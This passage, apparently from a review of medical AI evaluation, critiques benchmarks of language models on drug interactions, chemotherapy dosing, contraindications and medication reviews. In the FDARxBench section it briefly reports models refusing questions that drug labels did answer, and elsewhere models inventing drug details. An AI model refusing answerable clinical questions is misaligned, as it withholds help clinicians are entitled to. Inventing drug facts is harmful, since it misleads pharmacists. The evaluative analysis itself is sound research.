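Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a more careful set of 750 cases in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*. Three clinical pharmacists reviewed every case and settled disagreements by consensus. The severity categories came from Lexidrug, a drug reference that pharmacists use: A (no known interaction), B (no action needed), C (monitor the patient), D (consider changing the treatment), and X (avoid the combination).

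The team tested three models on three tasks, running each question nine times:

| Task | Score from guessing | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma-27B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a proposed category for two drugs is correct | 50% | 61.0% | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Choose which of two drugs interacts with a third | 50% | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |
| Find the interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs | 7–17% | 71.3% | 80.0% | 68.6% |

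Blotske and colleagues conclude that performance generally falls as tasks get more complex. But the drop from the second task to the third is partly due to guessing, which earns half the points in the second task and at most a sixth in the third. A simple correction is to subtract the guessing score from the model's score, then divide by the difference between a perfect score and the guessing score. For GPT-4o-mini on the second task, that gives (86.6 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 73%.

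After the same correction for a list of four drugs, which is the typical length, GPT-4o-mini's score falls from 73% to 66%, Llama's hardly changes (63% and 62%), and MedGemma's rises from 70% to 76%. The longer list was clearly harder only for GPT-4o-mini.

In the third task, each model still missed between 20% and 26% of the pairs in category X. The missed interactions included enoxaparin with alteplase, which together can cause severe bleeding, and phenytoin with apixaban, a combination that can leave a patient unprotected against clots.

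None of the three tasks measures whether a model can detect an interaction in the way a pharmacist must. In the second and third tasks, there is always an interaction, and the prompt includes this information. A pharmacist checking a prescription doesn't know whether it contains an interaction, and most of the difficulty is in ruling one out.

The first task includes 125 harmless pairs among its 250, but the results don't give a false-alarm rate for them. The model sees each pair twice, once with the right category and once with a wrong one, and judges whether the category is correct. "Recall" is therefore the share of correct categories that the model accepted, although Blotske and colleagues interpret it as an ability to identify interacting pairs. A model could reject "category C" for warfarin and capecitabine because it thinks the pair is more dangerous or because it thinks the pair is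 safe, and its answer would be the same in either case.

A study from a Turkish hospital comes closer to real work. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, took the medication lists of 101 intensive care patients on one day in September 2025. They asked ChatGPT-5 to report only interactions in categories D and X, then compared its alerts with the interaction checker in UpToDate, a clinical reference:

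| UpToDate's category for the pair | Alerts from ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|
| X: avoid the combination | 21 |
| D: consider changing the treatment | 59 |
| C: monitor the patient | 262 |
| B: no action needed | 35 |
| No known interaction | 349 |
| Total | 726 |

Only 80 of ChatGPT-5's 726 alerts, or 11%, were for pairs that UpToDate also put in category D or X. Nearly half of the alerts were for pairs with no known interaction. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 category D pairs. If it flagged the other 59, it caught about 70% of the pairs in that category.

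The paper's headline figures give a very different impression, with a positive predictive value of 81.5%, a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%. They measure whether ChatGPT-5 chose the same category as UpToDate for the 84 patients with a serious interaction. Ceylan and colleagues excluded the other 17 patients and treated category D as the positive result and X as the negative one. If ChatGPT-5 assigns D to a pair that UpToDate lists as X, this therefore counts as a false positive, though the doctor would still get a warning.

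They also seem to have swapped the rows and columns. By their own counts, UpToDate put 54 patients in category D and ChatGPT-5 put 44 of them there too, which makes the sensitivity 81.5% and the positive predictive value 69.8%. Hospital staff who read only the abstract might expect four out of five alerts to be real, when the count of alerts suggests about one in nine.

Ceylan and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5 rated 92.6% of the pairs with no known interaction as major, but that percentage covers only the pairs it flagged (323 of 349). It leaves out the harmless pairs that ChatGPT-5 correctly ignored. The prompt also allowed only two ratings, D and X.

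The number of drugs per patient allows a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Patients took 8.2 drugs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, which gives about 33 pairs per patient and 3,350 pairs in all. About 3,240 of these pairs were not serious by UpToDate's standard, and ChatGPT-5 flagged 646 of those. Its specificity was therefore around 80%, but eight out of nine of its alerts were false.

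The patient counts may also contain errors. The paper gives a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which is impossible if 84 of the 101 patients had a serious one. Some of the 349 alerts may be reasonable warnings that UpToDate lacks. A pharmacist could estimate how many by reviewing a sample.

Other studies have also found high sensitivity with low specificity. Ceylan and colleagues describe a test by Tayeb and colleagues on 500 oral surgery cases, in which ChatGPT-5 had a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 56.7%. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies, seven of which dealt with interactions or safety signals, and often found the same pattern. In one of the seven, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude frequently reported interactions that the reference standard didn't contain.

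The pattern isn't universal. Ceylan and colleagues also cite a study by Bischof and colleagues in which an unspecified version of ChatGPT found 80 interactions where conventional checkers found 280. Whether a model warns too often or too rarely probably depends on the prompt as well as the model's knowledge. Kim and colleagues report that access to a reliable source of drug information improved results in some evaluations.

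### Which interactions count?

All these scores depend on a reference standard, and interaction databases disagree. Ceylan and colleagues treat UpToDate as a comparator rather than as the truth because databases differ in which drugs they cover, how they judge evidence, what they consider clinically relevant and how they grade severity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two databases cover the same 1,000 drug pairs and each rates 20 as serious, but they agree on only 12 of these. A model that reproduced the first database perfectly would have a sensitivity of 100% against it but only 60% against the second, with eight missed interactions and eight false alarms. The choice of database would then affect measured sensitivity far more than the choice between a model that scores 90% and one that scores 95%.

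The same problem distorts comparisons with ordinary software. Blotske and colleagues write that rule-based checkers identify the interactions in their own databases perfectly. Any database matches itself perfectly, so this doesn't show that the software would catch every interaction that harms patients. A fair comparison would test both the software and the model against a third source.

Older datasets can also contain wrong or inconsistent labels. DDI-Corpus is a widely used collection of over 5,000 interactions from DrugBank and medical abstracts. Blotske and colleagues criticise it for listing warfarin and Coumadin as having no relation, although Coumadin is a brand of warfarin. It also gives aspirin and related painkillers conflicting labels, depending on the article.

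Researchers use DDI-Corpus to test whether a program can extract the interactions a text describes. If a sentence mentions warfarin and Coumadin without describing an interaction, "no relation" is the correct label for that sentence. The label becomes an error only when someone reuses it to test knowledge of pharmacology.

The evidence for some interactions is also too uncertain for a yes-or-no answer. Yiu and colleagues cite an analysis of 107 studies in which patients who took antibiotics around the start of immunotherapy had a death rate about 61% higher than those who didn't. Another analysis, of 41 studies with over 20,000 patients, found a 37% higher death rate among patients who took proton pump inhibitors, which are common acid-suppressing drugs. Antibiotics may disrupt gut bacteria that help the immune system, but patients who need them have infections, which could shorten their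 lives anyway.

Nearly one in four people with cancer takes a proton pump inhibitor, so the label for this combination could affect a large share of realistic cases. The fairest label is "uncertain", because "serious" would reward constant warnings based on weak evidence and "harmless" would penalise a model for mentioning a real concern. An answer should get credit for explaining the doubt and asking whether the patient still needs the inhibitor.

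For other pairs, Ceylan and colleagues suggest using several databases or a panel of experts. Benchmark developers could do both. Where the databases agree that a pair is serious or harmless, the label is fairly reliable. Where they disagree, pharmacists could rate the pair independently before discussing it, as the physicians did for NOHARM, and the developers could publish how often the pharmacists' ratings differed.

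Disputed pairs should stay in the test, because dropping them would leave only the easy questions and raise scores without any gain in safety. Reporting them as a separate group would keep them from distorting the main result. Every label also needs a date, because a database from May 2021 can't contain interactions of drugs that came later, and a test author could mistake the gap for evidence that a pair is harmless.

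### False alarms and alert fatigue

In the earlier example, 5% of medication lists contained a real interaction, and most flags were still false alarms. Serious interactions are rarer among single pairs of drugs, so an even larger share of flags will be false. Suppose a checker with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity examines 1,000 pairs, of which 20 have a serious interaction. It flags 19 of those 20, but it also flags 30% of the 980 harmless pairs, or 294, so a pharmacist would have to open 313 alerts to find 19 real problems.

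Raising the specificity helps a great deal:

| Specificity | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 19 | 294 | 6% |
| 90% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 99% | 19 | 10 | 66% |

Results would again look far better on a benchmark with equal numbers of serious and harmless drug pairs. At 70% specificity, about 76% of alerts would be correct instead of 6%.

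The number of alerts also grows quickly with the number of drugs, because *n* drugs form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Four drugs form six pairs, and eight form 28. A model with a specificity of 70% would raise about eight false alarms for a patient on eight drugs whose combinations were all safe. In the Turkish study, ChatGPT-5 gave at least one serious alert for each of the 17 patients who had no serious interaction in UpToDate.

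People who see too many warnings start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. A checker's sensitivity on a benchmark can therefore be much higher than the share of dangers that anyone acts on. If pharmacists faced with 313 alerts had time to read only a third of them, chosen more or less at random, they would find about six of the 19 real problems. A checker with a lower sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% would raise 66 alerts, 17 of them real. If the pharmacists read all 66, this checker would protect almost three times as many patients.

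Real pharmacists don't choose alerts at random, since they can often dismiss a silly one at a glance. A checker that sorts its alerts well by severity would make choosing easier by letting them read the worst ones first. ChatGPT-5's ratings didn't help much with this, because it gave the higher rating, X, to 12 of the 21 pairs that UpToDate lists as ones to avoid, but also to 26 pairs with no known interaction.

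Reporting sensitivity at a fixed workload, such as the share of serious interactions a model finds when it may raise no more than one alert per patient, makes it easier to compare models that warn at very different rates. The people who will read the alerts should set the limit, since a specialist cancer pharmacist may accept more of them than a doctor on a busy ward.

### What an interaction item should contain

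A good item gives the model a realistic patient and asks it to review the medicines, without revealing that anything is wrong. Here is an example for palbociclib and clarithromycin:

| Part of the item | Example |
|---|---|
| Patient | A 58-year-old woman with metastatic breast cancer and normal liver and kidney function, who now has a chest infection |
| Doses | Palbociclib 125 mg once a day; clarithromycin 500 mg twice a day by mouth; two other medicines that don't interact with either |
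| Timing | Day 5 of a 21-day course of palbociclib; clarithromycin due to start today for seven days |
| Expected severity | Serious |
| Expected mechanism | Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of palbociclib, which can lower her white blood cells further |
| Expected action | Choose an antibiotic that doesn't block the enzyme and check her blood count; if only clarithromycin will do, reduce the dose of palbociclib |

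The model receives the first three rows, and the other three belong to the answer key, along with the source and date of each label. Scoring the answer-key rows separately shows what went wrong. A model that identifies the interaction but advises the woman to stop her cancer treatment permanently has made an error of commission, and a point for the warning shouldn't offset it. A model that recommends the right antibiotic but classifies the interaction as mild has made a smaller mistake. Other prescribing skills, such as calculating doses, need their own tests, so the item supplies the normal doses.

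Each serious case also needs matched negatives, which change one detail to remove the danger. One version replaces clarithromycin with azithromycin, a related antibiotic that hardly affects the enzyme. The antibiotics' names share an ending, so a model that relies on the ending will probably flag both. In a second version, the woman finished her clarithromycin a month before her first dose of palbociclib. A model that reacts to the two drug names without taking account of the dates will still flag an interaction.

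If the woman takes ribociclib instead of palbociclib, azithromycin can be dangerous too, because it and ribociclib can both disturb the heart's rhythm. The expected mechanism and action are then different, so a model can't get full credit by memorising that azithromycin is the safe choice.

Tests of steroids with immunotherapy need matched cases in which the drugs stay the same but the reason for the steroid changes. In one, a woman with melanoma takes prednisolone for an inflamed bowel, and the right advice is to continue it and withhold the next dose of pembrolizumab. In another, a man about to start pembrolizumab has taken 20 mg of prednisolone a day for months for a rash that cleared long ago. His doctor should consider lowering the dose gradually before treatment starts, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. A third patient uses only a steroid inhaler and needs no warning.

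If the benchmark contained only matched pairs, serious interactions would be far more common than in practice, so it should also include ordinary medication lists with nothing to flag. These lists are easy to collect but tedious to check, and they let evaluators measure the false-alarm rate a pharmacist would face on a normal day.

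## Which other medication tasks need their own tests?

A model can be good at spotting drug interactions and bad at doses. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Believe in What Medical AI Says?*, tested 13 models on 5,243 Chinese-language questions about medicines, divided into six tasks. These are the results for five commercial models on four of the tasks:

| Model | Dosage | Who shouldn't take the drug | How the drug works | Interactions |
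|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoYi | 81.1% | 66.7% | 92.9% | 63.3% |
| GLM4 | 71.3% | 71.0% | 94.2% | 54.9% |
| Doubao | 71.3% | 54.2% | 92.8% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 69.4% | 92.1% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6% | 70.3% | 89.9% | 60.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked last of the eight commercial models on dosage but second on drug interactions and on identifying who shouldn't take a drug. Doubao tied for second on dosage but ranked last on identifying who shouldn't take a drug. All eight scored within five points of each other on how drugs work, so testing only that knowledge would hardly have shown a difference between them.

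Scores are safer to compare down a column than across a row because the tasks used different question formats. XiaoYi's lead should also be treated with caution, because its developer, iFlytek, employs the paper's authors, and another iFlytek model wrote the questions. These ties to iFlytek don't explain why the other companies' models rank differently from task to task. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the table is better evidence about the tasks than about today's products.

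### Contraindications, stated and implied

Some drugs are contraindicated for certain patients, such as methotrexate for a pregnant woman with psoriasis. In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 2,443 simulated consultations, of which 1,063 contained a contraindication and 1,380 a drug interaction. A language model wrote each doctor-patient conversation around a known risk. The model under test then chose among a drug unrelated to the symptoms, one that treats them but is unsafe for the patient, and one that treats them safely.

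Guessing would score 33%. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. The other seven models scored 34% to 46% on contraindications and 22% to 30% on interactions, which is worse than guessing. With 1,380 questions, chance can't explain a score of 22%, so something must have biased the models towards wrong answers.

The models may well have been choosing the unsafe drug, since it fits the symptoms. If so, they were making the mistake the benchmark was built to find. But a faulty answer key could produce the same results. The team counted a drug as safe if its entry in their database didn't list the risk mentioned in the conversation, so a gap in the database could make an unsafe drug the "right" answer. GPT-4, not a pharmacist, rated the cases for quality. Publishing how often each model chose the unsafe drug, and having pharmacists check a sample of those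 questions, would help separate the two explanations.

The paper's abstract also reports that models do worse when a conversation only implies a risk, but the results don't give separate scores for stated and implied risks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues infer the difference from the lower scores on interactions, which could have many other causes. A real difference would be important because patients often don't use the words on a drug label. For example, a woman might mention that her last period was nine weeks ago instead of saying that she is pregnant.

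A direct test would use the same case twice and change only that sentence. A model that avoids methotrexate in the first version but recommends it in the second can apply the rule but has failed to recognise a patient it covers. A third version, in which the woman had a hysterectomy years ago, would detect a model that avoids methotrexate for every woman.

### How wrong is a wrong dose?

Doctors base the dose of carboplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, on how well the patient's kidneys work. The usual formula comes from a 1989 study of 31 patients by Calvert and colleagues, which *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity* describes:

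Dose in mg = target AUC × (kidney filtration rate + 25)

AUC, or area under the curve, measures the patient's total exposure to the drug over time. The filtration rate is in millilitres per minute, and the added 25 accounts for carboplatin that leaves the body by other routes. For a target AUC of 5, a patient with a filtration rate of 60 needs 5 × (60 + 25), or 425 mg. A patient with a rate of 30 needs 5 × (30 + 25), or 275 mg.

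Suppose a benchmark asks for the second patient's dose. Dividing each wrong answer by 55 gives the exposure it would cause. The severity ratings are invented:

| Answer | Likely mistake | Error in dose | Resulting AUC | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 mg | Rounding | −2% | 4.9 | None |
| 150 mg | Left out the 25 | −45% | 2.7 | Moderate |
| 425 mg | Used an old kidney result of 60 | +55% | 7.7 | Severe |
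| 2,750 mg | Misplaced a decimal point | +900% | 50 | Severe |

Exact-match scoring would again give all four answers the same score, though the first is harmless and the third could leave the patient with dangerously few platelets, the cells that help blood clot. *Integrating International Consensus Guidelines for Anticancer Drug Dosing in Kidney Dysfunction*, which supports using the Calvert formula, notes a strong correlation between carboplatin exposure and the severity of this platelet loss.

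A dosing test therefore needs a clinical tolerance, meaning a margin of error that pharmacists would accept. A margin of 5% around 425 mg would allow doses from 404 to 446 mg. Each error outside the margin needs a severity rating that reflects the purpose of the treatment and whether the dose is too high or too low. The 150 mg dose might deserve a "severe" rating if the patient could still be cured.

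A carboplatin dosing question should supply the filtration rate or name the equation for estimating it, because a scoring tolerance can't make up for an unclear question. Calvert and colleagues measured filtration directly with a radioactive tracer, but hospitals now usually estimate it from a blood test. *Calvert Formula Modification for Optimized Carboplatin Dosing in Breast Cancer* cautions that a common estimate can differ substantially from the measured rate. If two equations gave 60 and 75 for the same patient, the doses would be 425 and 500 mg, an 18% difference, even with correct arithmetic.

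Doctors may not name the calculation they need, either. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) includes this difficulty in its test of medical calculators. Its writing instructions include a request for help with precise chemotherapy dosing that mentions the patient's weight and kidney function but no formulas, so the model has to choose the calculations itself. Scoring the choice of formula, the inputs and the arithmetic separately would show which part went wrong, and a hospital could use an ordinary calculator for the arithmetic.

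A dosing test also needs more than a few questions. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) compared three models from 2024 with 101 nurses on nine questions. A model that gets one dose in four wrong would have about a 1 in 13 chance of answering all nine correctly.

Checking a prescription is a different skill from calculating a dose, because the checker first has to notice the error. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, built RxBench around 14 types of prescription error. In its short-answer questions, the model reads a prescription, names the type of error and suggests a correction. On a 100-question subset that pharmacists also took, Gemini 2.5 Pro (a May 2025 preview) scored highest in the short-answer section, averaging 0.43 out of 1, while the most senior pharmacists averaged 0.32.

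The marking may partly explain these low scores, because an answer with the wrong error type gets zero even if the correction is right. A carboplatin dose that is too high for a patient with impaired kidneys could count as an "inappropriate dosing regimen" or as an "unsuitable patient population", since RxBench includes kidney impairment in the second. Someone who corrected the dose to 275 mg but chose the wrong one of these two labels would get zero. The pharmacists also had two hours for 100 questions and couldn't look anything up, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether pharmacists or models would catch more errors at work.

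### Reviewing a whole record

In a medication review, a clinician reads the patient's record, looks for problems with any of the medicines and decides what to change. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested gpt-oss-120b on this task using the records of real patients in north-west England. The model, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had no access to drug references or guidelines.

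The team selected 300 patients so that difficult cases would be common. One hundred met at least one of ten indicators of risky prescribing. Another hundred met none but were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and recent contact with their GP. The last hundred also met none, and the model had flagged half of them. After the team removed 23 patients for data problems, an experienced clinician reviewed the other 277 and marked the model's answers:

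| What the model got right | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged something when there was a problem | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| Identified all the patient's problems correctly | 121 of 206 | 59% |
| Identified them all and proposed the right action | 71 of 206 | 34% |
| Flagged nothing when there was no problem | 59 of 71 | 83% |

The model got the whole case right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. That figure includes the 59 for whom the right answer was to do nothing. Among patients who needed a change, it found every problem and the right action only about a third of the time.

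The perfect sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. The clinician could see the model's answers while reviewing each case, which probably made the clinician more likely to agree with them. In repeat runs, patients the model had not flagged the first time stayed unflagged only 63% of the time. Normand and colleagues calculated that this inconsistency should limit accuracy on the yes-or-no question to about 88%, yet the clinician agreed with the model 95.7% of the time. The model left only 59 patients unflagged in the main test, so the clinician had few chances to find someone whose problems the model had missed entirely.

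The team found 178 failures and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident for the information available | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without consulting a specialist about the risk of relapse |
| Standard guidance that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier |
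| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, when the patient needed both to reach 3.75 mg |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Mistaking Monomil XL, a heart medicine, for an opioid |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Failures to apply knowledge in context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. Normand and colleagues conclude that giving models more medical knowledge won't fix most of the problem. Their conclusion is partly supported by the fact that they told the model doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose, but it still flagged such combinations as mistakes.

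The same instructions may have caused some of the overconfidence. They asked for specific actions and ruled out specialist referrals that didn't specify what needed to happen. A doctor under those rules might also recommend stopping methotrexate too soon. The team acknowledges this. Rerunning the 51 cases with permission to ask for more information would show how much of the overconfidence remains. The records also lacked free-text notes, where a GP might have explained why the 80-year-old stopped her medicines.

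A clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice without checking it, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, advice to stop a drug that controlled a patient's heart rate, could have caused severe harm. These results come from routine care, and mistakes in a cancer clinic can do more harm. The model's average score also fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more, which is a concern in oncology because many patients take many drugs.

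Chase, Most and Xu (2025) counted life-threatening errors separately when testing models on complex drug regimens. Clinicians who reviewed the models' recommendations continued 54.6% to 67.3% of the medicines, depending on the model. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of life-threatening errors.

### Which drug caused the reaction?

Once a patient has been harmed, someone has to work out which drug was responsible. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models on this task using 50 reports from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events. Each report listed two to 11 drugs, and 40% of the drugs listed were cancer or immune-system medicines.

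Three pharmacy experts rated how likely each drug was to have caused the reaction, and the drugs with the highest rating became the primary suspects. ChatGPT 5.2 (Instant) and Gemini 3 Pro, tested in early 2026, named one of these suspects 91.1% of the time. Pharmacy students did so 87.2% of the time, and the suspects named in the original reports matched the experts' choices 77.8% of the time.

The scoring was generous because a model got full credit for naming one suspect drug, even when the experts had named four. The experts named two or more suspects in 28 of the 45 reports that counted towards these results, and a doctor deciding which medicines to restart would need to know about all of them. Explaining a reaction afterwards also doesn't show that a model would have warned about the drug beforehand.

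The other five reports might have been the most useful for testing safety. Every drug in them had a start date after the reaction, so the experts named no suspect, and the team left these cases out of the scores. The models had instructions to name one drug in every report. Allowing "none of these can be assessed from the dates given" as an answer would test whether a model avoids naming a drug when the evidence doesn't support any choice.

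### Drugs that don't exist

A name on a medication list may not be a drug. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can recognise fabricated medicines. According to Mo and colleagues, models in that study mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. In their own study of drug-name endings, Mo and colleagues attached real endings to everyday words. Models tended to treat "tablecillin" as a medicine and make up properties for it.

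Instructions can reduce this problem. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* describes a study of 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, in which a one-line warning in the prompt sharply reduced the false information. When Mo and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, the models accepted fewer fake drugs but also recognised slightly fewer real ones. A test of fabricated medicines should therefore also include real drugs that are rare or newly approved, or a model could pass by treating every unfamiliar name as fake.

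Models can also invent details when the question contains no fake name. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* found that models performed satisfactorily on China's pharmacist licensing exam, but several made up drug names, doses or side effects when answering obscure questions.

Newer models still make up details about medicines. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested how well models read outpatient prescriptions from India. Over about 600 runs per model, Muse Spark 1.2 made up 446 details, Gemini 3.1 Pro 530, Claude Opus 5 549 and GPT-5.6 600, or between 0.7 and 1.0 per run. Most involved the generic name, which the prescriptions didn't print and the models had to infer. The models more often gave a false active ingredient for a medicine on the prescription than made up a medicine that wasn't there. Leaving the generic name blank would have been safer, because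 a false ingredient could lead a pharmacist to check the wrong drug for interactions.

### When should declining to answer earn credit?

Ordinary accuracy scores encourage guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than a blank. One remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*w* for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns more than declining on average only when

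*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 24, the weight NOHARM gives to severe harm, it should answer only when it is more than 96% likely to be right. Benchmark designers can therefore set the penalties so that a model needs more certainty to answer a question about a carboplatin dose than one about the best time of day to take a vitamin.

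Some questions can't be answered from the information provided, and a model should earn full credit for declining them. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) has 17,223 questions about US drug labels, including 3,935 of this kind. Leading models declined about 99% of the unanswerable questions but also refused too many that the label did answer. Llama-8B had the best overall refusal score (0.80), although it was the least accurate of the ten models at answering from a full label. GPT-5.2 had the worst refusal score (0.70). Knowing when to decline therefore appears to need its own test.

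The team treated a label question as unanswerable if a key term didn't appear anywhere in the label, so some answerable questions may have been misclassified. For example, a question about "low platelets" might be marked unanswerable even if the label discusses thrombocytopenia, the medical name for the same problem, and a model that answered it correctly would lose credit.

A benchmark that rewards a model for declining whatever it doesn't know can give a weak model a high score for refusing everything. Wu, Huang and colleagues add up correct answers and correct refusals, then divide by the number of questions. HuatuoGPT2, a medical model, correctly answered only 18.7% of the questions about who shouldn't take a drug. If refusing a question it would have got wrong counts as correct, it could score 81.3% by refusing everything, above the 71.0% that the best model scored by answering.

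Full credit for declining should therefore depend on what the case lacks, not on what the model doesn't know. The reply should also identify what is missing. For carboplatin with a target AUC of 5, the rule could look like this:

| Case | Full credit | No credit, or a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Filtration rate of 60 | 425 mg, within the tolerance | Telling the doctor to ask a pharmacist |
| No kidney result | Asking for one before giving a dose | Assuming normal kidneys |
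| Prescription for "dimiplatin", an invented name | Asking the prescriber to check the name | Giving any dose |

A model that doesn't know the Calvert formula would score zero for declining the first case. That is better than the penalty for a dangerous guess, but lower than the score of a model that can calculate the dose.

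## How should questions be reworded to test whether answers hold?

The carboplatin case with a filtration rate of 60 has one right answer, 425 mg, but doctors could describe the same patient in many ways. To find out whether a model's answer holds, researchers change the question and ask again. Some changes should leave the dose alone, and others should alter it:

| What changes | Example | Right answer |
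|---|---|---|
| Drug name | Paraplatin, a brand name, instead of carboplatin | 425 mg |
| Irrelevant history | The patient broke a wrist ten years ago | 425 mg |
| Typing | "pateint" instead of "patient" | 425 mg |
| A fact that matters | A new blood test puts the filtration rate at 30 | 275 mg |
| Instructions to the model | "Think step by step" | 425 mg |

An invariance test changes details that should not affect the answer and checks that the answer stays the same. Benchmarks also need changes that should alter the answer, because a model that answered "425 mg" to every question would pass the invariance test. Benchmarks should test changes to the model's instructions separately, because a hospital can fix those instructions in advance but can't control how a patient writes.

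Clinicians have to decide which changes are harmless. A misspelled "patient" is harmless, but a misspelling halfway between vincristine and vinblastine is not, because these two chemotherapy drugs have different doses. The safest reply is to ask which drug the doctor means. Models may not detect such errors. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.721 at spotting misspelled drug names, compared with 0.855 for a specialised model.

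### Swapping generic names for brand names

Before their study of cancer drugs, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of swapping drug names in two sets of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA (the latter from Indian medical entrance exams). They called the resulting dataset RABBITS (*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, 2024).

The team started with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US government drug vocabulary. They removed names that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", and used a program to make the swaps. Two physicians then read the questions and found several kinds of error. Some brands contained a second drug, some were for animals, and some were skin treatments that had been swapped into questions about injections. Other names, such as insulin and caffeine, referred to substances that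 also occur naturally in the body or in food.

After more filtering, a physician chose one brand for each generic drug, which left 525 pairs. The program made the swaps again, and the two physicians removed any question that was still ambiguous or inconsistent. The final set had 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Without these checks, the team might have marked models wrong on questions that no longer made sense.

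Gallifant and colleagues report that scores fell by 1% to 10% when brand names replaced generic drug names. Of the 23 models, 21 did worse, and the average drop was about 4 points. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7% and Claude 3 Opus from 86.1% to 81.6%, while Gemini 1 Pro gained 4 points. Some of the commercial models' scores look doubtful. GPT-3.5 got 97% of the original questions right and the much stronger GPT-4o only 90%, which suggests a mix-up or a scoring error.

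The researchers suggest that contamination explains the drops, since a model that had memorised a question might get it wrong when a name was changed. They searched Dolma, a large open collection of training text, and found overlaps with 99% of MedQA's test questions and 34% of MedMCQA's. If memorised wording caused the drops, we would expect scores to fall further on MedQA, but they fell further on MedMCQA.

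Gallifant and colleagues think contamination explains this too, presumably because a model that has memorised a question can still recognise it with one name changed. If so, a small drop could mean either sound knowledge or thorough memorisation. Their check on a model trained only on Dolma doesn't settle this. Its MedQA score didn't fall, but it was only 31% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, so it had little room to fall.

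A simpler explanation is that training data contains much less text about drugs under their brand names. In the Dolma corpus, the median generic name on the team's list appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Large models could still match over 97% of the brand and generic pairs, but matching two names is easier than using everything known about a drug when a question uses its rarer name.

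The best evidence for memorisation comes from two versions of Llama-3-8B with extra medical training. They scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, but lost 14 and 15 points after the swap, about twice as much as the ordinary version. Much of their gain from the extra training seems to have depended on familiar wording.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies have reused the idea with their own questions. *TxAgent* (2025) also replaced drug names with descriptions, and GPT-4o identified the right drug from them only 55.8% of the time. *ColdDDI* (2026) replaces both drug names in an interaction question with synonyms and changes nothing else in the prompt, so a large fall in the score would suggest that the model had memorised the names. Rerunning RABBITS on today's leading models would show how much their scores fall, which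 neither study measures.

Swapping a drug's generic and brand names is realistic. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined how models name psychiatric drugs and found that when they mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, they used the brand name Zoloft in 35% of answers to patients and 17% of answers to clinicians. A patient who learns the name Zoloft from a chatbot may well use it in the next question.

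### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each answer 100 cases in 10 wordings, and both get 900 of the 1,000 answers right. Model A fails one wording of every case. Model B fails all ten wordings of 10 cases, giving the same wrong answer each time, and gets the other 90 cases right throughout. Three measures describe their results:

- **Mean accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right.
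- **Flip rate** is the share of pairs of wordings, within the same case, that produce different answers.
- **Worst-case accuracy** is the share of cases that the model gets right in every wording.

Ten wordings form 45 pairs. Model A's one wrong answer differs from its nine right ones, so the answers disagree in 9 of the 45 pairs, a flip rate of 20%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
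| Flip rate | 20% | 0% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 90% |

A patient who asks one question, with the case and wording picked at random, has a 10% chance of a wrong answer from either model. A hospital could fix Model A's errors by asking each question in three wordings and taking the majority answer, which would always be right because only one wording of each question fails. Rewording wouldn't help with Model B, which gets the same ten cases wrong in every wording. If those cases had something in common, such as poor kidney function, the hospital could avoid using the model for those patients, but until someone noticed the pattern, they would get bad advice every time.

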